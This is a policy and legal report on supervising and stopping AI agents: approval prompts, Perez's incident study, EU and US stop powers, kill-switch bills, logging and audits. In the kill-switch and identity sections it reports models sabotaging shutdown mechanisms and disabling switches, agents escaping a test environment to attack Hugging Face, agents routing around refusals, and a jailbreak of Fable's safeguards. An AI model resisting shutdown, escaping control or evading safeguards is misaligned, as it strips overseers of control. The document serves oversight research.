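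An alternative is to request approval only for consequential actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. If a person reviewed only those, 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests, which would take less than five minutes at 33 seconds each. But it is difficult to recognise which actions matter. For example, an agent may copy forbidden data into a file and, several steps later, send the harmless-looking file to an approved recipient.

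Hossain and colleagues tested what a reviewer needs to see in such cases. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
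| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With better prompts, volunteers therefore took roughly twice as long per decision and blocked a few more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows is estimated at eight points but could be anything from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. Volunteers who see an unsafe request half the time are also probably more alert than someone who sees one a month.

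An enforced waiting period disables the approve button for a while. The evidence on this is indirect, but time pressure did not change how often experts accepted wrong advice in the pathology experiment, so extra seconds alone may achieve little. There is better support for making people decide before they see the machine's answer, which reduced over-reliance in research cited by *Trusting the Tool*. The hospital could ask the pharmacist to enter an expected dose first. But if each review then took six minutes instead of five, the pharmacist could complete only ten an hour, and with 11 orders arriving every hour the queue would keep growing.

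A warning based on other models takes less of the reviewer's time. In a trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* added ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating to each recommendation. Diagnostic scores rose by 7.6 percentage points. The rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families, so each case required three more model runs. The rating could also stay green if all three models made the same error as ChatGPT.

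With a cancellation window, an action goes ahead after a delay unless someone objects. Harmless actions then need no effort from the supervisor, but harmful ones also go ahead if nobody is watching. Suppose a supervisor checks the list of pending actions every 15 minutes and each action waits for ten. The supervisor sees about two-thirds of the actions in time and, if they recognise half of the harmful ones they see, stops only about a third of all harmful actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing in each permission request whether the action can be undone. This would help users decide which actions need a delay, though the proposal has no measured effect. The study also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so cancelling one action may not be enough.

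Rotation replaces reviewers before they tire. If it kept refusals at the early-session rate in Anthropic's test, reviewers would catch about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%, but they would still miss about five out of six. Each handover also takes time, and the new reviewer lacks the previous one's knowledge of the task.

Planted errors give reviewers practice and let managers measure how many errors reviewers catch. If the hospital inserted 50 wrong doses over several months and pharmacists caught 40, it could estimate the detection rate at 80%, give or take about 11 points. At 12 reviews an hour, the 50 reviews would take pharmacists just over four hours. Because pharmacists might approve some of the planted orders, the hospital would need another way to keep them from reaching the cabinet.

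## How harmful AI systems are stopped, and who may stop them

Reviewers who approve an AI system's actions one at a time miss many errors, and sometimes the only way to prevent further harm is to stop the whole system. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) studied how often AI systems are stopped, who or what stops them, and which laws give anyone the power to do so. His cases come from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit organisation's collection of public reports of harm and near misses involving AI.

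### What stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered the questions for the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Where the models disagreed, he followed a procedure fixed before he resolved the full set. He personally decided the disputed cases that involved physical harm or autonomous systems.

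In 972 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began to post racist messages, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Built-in technical stops account for only 13% of the total, but this figure may undercount those that work well, because a stop that acts quickly enough to prevent the harm often leaves nothing to report.

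The 80% also depends on what counts as a stop. Perez does not count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete, so he recorded no stop when a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one running into a small child. Yet he counted Uber's suspension of road tests after the Tempe crash, and it is hard to see how the two cases differ. He reports that resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

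### Missing authority and missing technology

The study also asked whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez found no incident in which it was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an available one and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. The split varies greatly with the kind of system:

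| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Produces an output and takes no further action | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

"Agentic" here covers any system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, including self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The 5-to-30 split is therefore mainly evidence about vehicles and robots. A car may be unable to recognise a hazard in time, as when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky in 2016. A hospital that wants to stop a software agent can often revoke its password, but six cases are too few to show how often that would fail.

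Some of the cases of missing authority can also be read another way. American judges used COMPAS, a program that predicts rearrest, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Perez classes this as missing authority because nobody had set up a way to review, suspend or withdraw the program. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS and allowed its use with cautions. One could say that the court could have stopped its use but declined to.

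People also fail to use visible stop controls. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but reminding staff where the stop is and that they may use it takes little effort.

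### Weaknesses in the counts

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Because most incidents had no stop, coders answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed on what stopped the system about 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Kappa for the MAST scheme for failures of multi-agent systems was 0.88. Kappa tends to look low when one answer is very common, but 0.32 is still weak support for fine distinctions about feasibility.

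Perez resolved the disagreements before he recorded whether authority or technology was missing, so the split of 506 to 126 has no agreement score. He also rechecked 24 incidents, mostly hard ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

Under the study's most important coding rule, the gap counted as legal whenever AI-generated content, such as a deepfake, spread through platforms. The study's reason was that victims mainly lacked a legal duty to invoke and a remedy that works across borders. But the study also recorded that reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible, so the gap could equally be called technical. If 191 of the 506 cases were reclassified as technical, missing technology would become the more common problem. Informational harms, the category that includes many deepfakes, account for 236 of the 506. The finding for agentic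 systems depends much less on this rule, but Perez warns that the models' ratings matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it.

The database includes near misses, but successful stops often go unreported, so the 80% may also be much higher than the share of all harmful episodes that continue unchecked.

### Stop powers in forty instruments

Perez reviewed 40 AI laws, technical standards, international commitments and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law target a system in operation. The others mostly require suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it. In California, for instance, a provider must revoke a customer's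 licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The older Korean act lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. It also lets the authorities order a suspension or recall.

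The count of seven understates how many AI systems a public authority can stop, because the survey excludes laws about older activities that now use AI. For example, it leaves out California's robotaxi rules, which let local officials order cars out of an emergency zone. The survey includes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which provide for delaying or withholding models but contain no procedure for halting one that is already running.

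A further difficulty is that an AI agent runs in several places at once, usually under the control of different companies:

| Where someone can halt it | Who usually controls this | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The connection to tools | Organisation using the agent | Retries, or the same task through another tool |
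| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or a cloud company | The program, if someone restarts it elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program and the tool calls it has made |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, because export controls cover only their purchase |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems, while records may be lost |

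In the hospital, the supplier could stop the dosing model, but the cabinet could still release a dose that the pharmacist had just approved. The hospital could lock the cabinet but could not stop the model at other hospitals. Perez found no law that covers halting operations at several of these places at once, or that requires the companies involved to cooperate in doing so.

### Who may use the EU's stop powers

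The EU AI Act divides its powers among people who may never speak to one another:

| Provision | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state |
| Article 26 | The organisation using the system | Suspend its own use, which it must do if it has reason to think the system may present a risk |
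| Article 93 | The European Commission | Require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

If the hospital's dosing agent counted as high-risk, the supplier would have to build in a way for a pharmacist to stop it. If the hospital suspected that the agent posed a risk even when staff followed the instructions, it would have to suspend the agent and inform the supplier and the national authority. The Commission could act against the general-purpose language model the agent runs on, and a provider that ignored the Commission could be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

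No public authority can use the Article 14 stop directly. National authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling a system in use, but only under market rules that don't refer to the stop. Under Article 26, a hospital has to judge the risk largely from the supplier's own instructions, and if it suspends the agent, other hospitals can go on using it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. When they apply, companies will have to work out what a "safe state" is, because the act does not define the term.

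### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first major halt of a leading AI model in the United States did not rely on any of the AI laws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

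On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, which left little time to devise a narrower response. Americans, whom the order did not target, lost access, as did the defenders who used Mythos 5 to protect computer systems. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

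The government cited a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Officials disclosed no specific national-security finding and did not publish the order, so outsiders cannot judge whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Much of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, which opposed the withdrawal.

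How much disruption a stop causes depends partly on how finely the operator can divide the service beforehand. Anthropic could have prepared by recording every user's nationality, but that would have burdened millions of people for an order that perhaps nobody expected. Other divisions are less burdensome. If the hospital records which version of the summarising agent was used for each dose, it can hold only the doses from a faulty version instead of halting them all.

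### Safe states and conditions for restarting

A stopped train endangers the one behind it. An 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway therefore required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail. If another train ran over them, the explosions were the signal for its driver to stop. An AI agent that halts without notifying the other agents can cause similar trouble, because they may wait for it indefinitely or continue with old data.

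A system also has to stay safe after it is halted. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed, and nothing was left running to supply the air brakes. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules on how to secure a parked train, not on when to stop one.

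For an AI agent, the equivalent of setting the hand brakes is to cancel scheduled tasks, revoke passwords and deal with half-finished work. The hospital would have to find every dose that a pharmacist had approved but the cabinet had not released, and tell the wards. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and after seeing little or no response, about 13 climbed out onto the track.

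Aviation offers the clearest model for restarting a stopped system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two fatal crashes, but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. It lifted the ban 20 months later, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. After two battery incidents on the Boeing 787 in 2013, the FAA allowed flights to resume once operators had modified the battery by an approved method, whether or not the accident investigation was complete.

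The FAA required evidence that operators had removed the danger. This is stricter than the fixed reopening times of stock exchanges, but it can be less than the full explanation that Tomašev and colleagues would require before AI agents fully resume. For the hospital's dosing agent, the tests with invented patients could provide this evidence, provided that someone other than the supplier checked the results.

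Perez found no AI law that specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. Fable 5 returned through a comparable process without such a law. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the known method, the government checked the classifier, and access resumed in stages. This removed one demonstrated weakness, but a language model can have many others, so it was narrower evidence for a restart than an approved battery repair.

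### The AI Kill Switch Act and related bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The House referred the bill to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and in early October it had not become law. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

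These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup. The company would carry out any order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get no direct access to the company's servers.

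The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment of the system's abilities or actions from a monitor
- pursuit of a goal that neither developer nor operator intended.

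The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill does not set an expiry date for orders or conditions for restarting.

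The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack during a structured test. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill also might not allow an order against an unreleased model like the main one in that attack, because it defines covered companies by the technology they offer to outsiders.

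Two related proposals in Congress are the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran introduced in June, and the FRONTIER AI Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The first would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), but reporting is separate from the power to stop a system.

California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. The state's narrower PAUSE Act, which also failed, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 recommends controls and audits, but Perez notes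 that it does not provide for halting a system.

### Late stops, surviving copies and lost services

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The bill's emergency power supports his point, since it begins only after an incident. The EU act is also slow, giving a supplier up to ten days to report a serious incident in which someone has died. If a faulty dosing model served 500 hospitals, each giving 200 doses a day, and got one dose in 1,000 dangerously wrong, it would produce about 1,000 dangerous doses in those ten days.

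This is a better argument against relying on government orders than against requiring companies to be able to stop their systems. The Fable withdrawal suggests that a company can take a model offline within hours once somebody decides to, but that is too slow to stop an agent that trades or moves money in seconds. Perez therefore proposes delaying the final effect of certain actions, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Because this would also slow legitimate transfers, he would delay only actions whose possible harm justifies the wait.

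Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and then stop improving. Knight Capital shows that the risk is real, because its staff thought the firm complied with the Market Access Rule when it could not halt its own router. But that failure also supports testing whether stops work, which the bill partly provides for by having the government verify that a company has carried out an order. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu predicts instead that developers able to shut down their agents will release products faster, but neither side offers measurements.

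Another objection is that a stop may not reach every copy of a model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models may copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have observed attempts at all three. Perez describes experiments with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, models resisted about 16% of the time. Among the 1,213 incidents, he found only two that resembled resistance, one of which was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

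A model can act only through an ordinary program that carries out its output, and people can stop that program by closing an account or cutting a connection. This works only if they know about every copy and every account. A developer can switch off its own servers but not a copy that someone else has downloaded. Compliance with a legal order to delete a model is also hard to verify. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models built from users' faces, it relied on the company's sworn statement as proof of deletion.

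An agent should not obey every stop command, because the person giving it may be an impostor. In one case, a stranger changed his display name to the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator rights. Agents therefore need to check who is giving a stop command, which takes time in an emergency. For equipment that can hurt someone nearby, Perez would add a manual control that anyone present can use, as on an escalator, and accept some misuse.

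The objection about essential services is the hardest to answer in general, because the harm from stopping a system depends on what relies on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concern about continuity for businesses that use the models. The bill would require the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but its clause on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate.

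A broad stop can do damage that outlasts it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension, partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government issued a second order to the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

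Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI stop, such as triage or payment authorisation. A hospital would therefore need enough staff to run its fallback. If working out a dose by hand takes ten minutes, one pharmacist can complete six an hour. With nine orders arriving every hour, a four-hour stop would leave about 12 patients waiting for their medicine. The hospital could measure the backlog in a drill on a quiet night, with a second pharmacist ready to clear it.

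## Logs, incident reports and audits: the rules and the practice

A hospital that has stopped its dosing agent needs to know what went wrong before restarting it, and may be able to find out from its own logs. Other hospitals that use the same agent learn of the fault only if somebody reports it to them or to an authority.

### What the logs must contain

Bengio and colleagues want an audit trail to record an agent's inputs and tool uses, and also how it divided its goal into steps, which plans it rejected and how the documents it retrieved influenced it. When several agents share a task, an investigator needs six kinds of record. The table illustrates them with the overdose in the hospital example.

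| Record | What it holds in the hospital | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The notes and test results that each agent received | Whether the kidney result was missing from the notes or the summarising agent left it out |
| Actions | Each tool use, with its settings and result | Whether the dosing agent ever looked for a kidney result |
| Handoffs | Each message as sent and as received | Whether the result disappeared in the summary or in transmission |
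| Versions | The model, instructions and rules in use at the time | Which other patients received doses from the same faulty version |
| Permissions | What each agent was allowed to do at that moment | Whether an agent exceeded its authority or the hospital had given it too much |
| Identity | The agent, and the person or organisation responsible for it | Who can explain the decision, correct the agent or switch it off |

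Staff also have to be able to match records across the logs. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each run that produces a model. Similarly, the hospital needs to give each dose a case number that appears in all three suppliers' logs. Without one, staff would have to match entries by time. If the suppliers' clocks differed by a few seconds, the check could appear to come before the proposal it checked.

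Bengio and colleagues assign the job of keeping records consistent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that passes tasks between agents. If the hospital connected the three agents itself, it has that job, even though it built none of them.

Even complete technical logs can omit the human part of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised, and that a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not capture these. The hospital's log might show that the pharmacist approved the dose at 14:02, but not whether the pharmacist had opened the original notes or had assumed that the checking agent read them.

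The hospital could record what was on the screen and which documents the pharmacist opened. That would have revealed the problem here, because the screen showed only the summary. But it would also mean monitoring staff closely, and opening a document is weak evidence of reading it.

### Making changes to a log visible

Investigators also need logs they can trust. Suppliers facing lawsuits and intruders trying to hide both have reason to alter entries. Bengio and colleagues describe AGENTSAFE, an IBM framework that ties each agent action to a cryptographic chain of evidence.

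Such chains usually rely on a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if the text changes at all. Each entry's code depends on the entry itself, rₙ, and on the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

If someone changes the entry for one dose, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the hospital would have to deposit the latest one somewhere that person cannot reach, perhaps with a regulator once a day. If someone then changed an older entry, the recalculated codes would not match the deposited one.

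The chain protects entries only after they are written. If the summarising agent records a false statement, or the software never logs a handoff, the codes will still match.

### Tying an agent to a responsible person

Agents often work with their user's password, so nobody can tell from a log whether a doctor did something or an agent did it in the doctor's name. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites, wants agents to act explicitly "on behalf of" a user. According to Bengio and colleagues, the agent would then prove who it is and what the user has permitted, and every service it contacted could record both.

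Tracing an agent's work to the person who authorised it is harder when the agent exists only briefly. An agent may create a helper for one task and delete it seconds later, so the helper needs a temporary identity linked to whoever authorised the work. Other agents may keep running after that person has left, as when a doctor sets up an agent to reorder a patient's medicine every month and then leaves the hospital. Bengio and colleagues say organisations need a policy on whether the permission then expires, passes to someone else or requires renewal. They also want deployers to verify an agent's identity again when its underlying model changes.

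Several companies have built parts of this. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so a thief cannot use them elsewhere. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, and Cloudflare offers a related system that lets websites check such signatures. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own product descriptions, so it shows what customers can buy but not how many use it.

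The Hugging Face incident shows the need for agent identity and its limits. Perez writes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A signature on each request would have identified the source at once. But agents that have escaped from a test environment may send requests without the signing software or use stolen credentials. A website that refused all unsigned requests would also turn away legitimate programs that have not adopted the signing standard. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

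### The EU's duties and their new dates

The EU AI Act turns some of this into law for high-risk systems:

| Duty | Who has it | What the act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Supplier | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Record-keeping (Articles 19 and 26) | Supplier and user organisation | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
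| Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) | Supplier and user organisation | Watch the system in use, and collect and analyse data on its performance |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Supplier | Report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them |

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the logs must help people identify risks and unplanned changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the supplier and the user. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from physical features such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

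No such list of required log entries exists for a dosing agent, so its supplier could log every proposed dose and still leave out the summary on which each was based. Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Article 12 clearly requires automatic logging but does not mention tampering. How complete the logs must be depends on what counts as traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

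The six-month minimum may also be too short. If a patient's family complains to the hospital after a year, the summarising agent's supplier may already have lawfully deleted its part of the record.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in employment or critical infrastructure, must now comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of them, must comply from 2 August 2028. A dosing agent that counts as a medical device would normally fall into the later group. The lawmakers' reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready,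 which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The delay lasts longer for systems already in use. A system on the market before its group's date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged dosing agent that lacks the required logging. Suppliers often replace language models, so the exemption may not last long, but someone will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

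The starting date for incident reports is less clear. The amendment postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but Article 73 is outside those sections. An online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, puts the start of reporting in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other duties. The central bank's reading is more workable because a supplier can hardly report on high-risk systems before the definition of such systems applies.

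### What suppliers must report in the EU

The general deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days after the supplier or the user organisation becomes aware of it. The deadline is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. The supplier may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

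Within these limits, a supplier must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or probably did. Reporting therefore depends on logging. If the hospital cannot trace the overdose to the summary, its doctors may attribute the death to the patient's kidney disease, in which case the incident will not be reported.

For medical devices, however, the act limits these reports to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries fall under the separate reporting rules for devices. The same error could go to either of two authorities, depending on whether the dosing agent is a medical device, and neither might see the whole pattern.

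After an incident, the supplier must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence but is not a full duty to preserve it. Perez found that none of the 40 instruments he surveyed fully specifies what people must preserve when they stop a system. A sensible rule for the hospital would be to save a copy of the model version, instructions and logs before anyone repairs the system.

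The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office can order a company to give access to a system, explain it and retain data and documents, and it can appoint outside auditors to help. A company that refuses an inspection or withholds information faces a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### Reports and audits in American states

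California's SB 53, which covers the developers of the most capable models, became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and its reporting duties began in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, restrictions and assessed risks.

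The law defines incidents narrowly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they include a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would not qualify as such a loss of control, since nobody was reported hurt. The hospital's overdose probably would not either, because a model that omits a line from a summary is not out of control in the ordinary sense.

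The report can be brief. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state would have to ask for more information to reconstruct a failure involving several agents. Members of the public can also report incidents, which matters because a developer may not know about harm at a customer's site.

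California keeps incident reports confidential. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts them from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. Other developers and hospitals will have to rely on annual anonymised summaries, which must begin by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but a summary without names or technical details may do little to help a hospital find out whether its own dosing agent has the reported fault.

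New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for large developers to report a safety incident. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a developer with good records can send a useful report in three days, while one without them may learn little more in 15 days.

A California Assembly committee analysis describes a draft bill that would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give enough qualified auditors time to establish themselves, but the final law dropped the requirement. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. If there are still too few qualified auditors by then, some early audits in Illinois may be superficial.

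An audit that checks whether a company follows its own protocol does not establish whether the protocol is adequate, as Knight Capital's compliance review showed. An auditor of the hospital would learn more by running the test with a deleted kidney result and asking staff to find the fault in the logs.

The controls and audits in the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary. A company that breaks its promise may lose some public trust, while one that fails to report an incident under California's law faces civil penalties. But the companies could adopt the accord's measures at once, whereas the EU's main duties are more than a year away.

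### Shared suppliers

Two otherwise unconnected hospitals are coupled if they use the same model. A faulty update can reach both on the same day, and an outage forces both to use their fallbacks at once. The hospitals may not know they share a model, because each deals with a different company and only those companies know whose model they use.

An average failure rate can hide the risk that many hospitals lose their AI dosing agents at once. Suppose 500 hospitals each lose theirs on one day in 100, and there are enough relief pharmacists to help 50 hospitals at a time. If the failures are independent, about five hospitals need help on an average day, and the relief staff almost never run out. If all 500 use the same model and lose it together, the average is still five a day, but on one day in 100 all 500 need help and 450 get none.

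Financial regulators have gone furthest in addressing dependence on technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, consider whether they depend too heavily on one, and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury designates critical third parties and financial regulators set rules for the services those parties provide.

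Both regimes reduce opacity more than coupling. Supervisors can see from a register that 40 banks depend on one cloud company, but the banks may keep depending on it. An exit plan is little help in a sudden outage if moving to another supplier takes months. Both regimes are meant to protect the financial system, so they cover a model that many hospitals share only if banks also rely on it heavily.

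The EU AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, requires the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the supplier needs to comply. Breaches can now lead to fines. Free, open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

In the hospital's case, this would help the dosing agent's supplier obtain information from the company whose model it rents. If the summarising agent comes from a different supplier and is sold as a separate system, that supplier would not have to share its logs with the dosing agent's supplier. The hospital would have to negotiate that access itself, preferably before buying either system, because separate contracts may otherwise leave no one responsible for failures between the two.

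### Costs in storage, privacy and secrecy

Storage is probably the smallest cost for agents that work with text. If the hospital dispenses 2,000 doses a day and the full record of each takes up half a megabyte, the records would fill one gigabyte a day, or about 180 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Video from a fleet of cars would need far more space.

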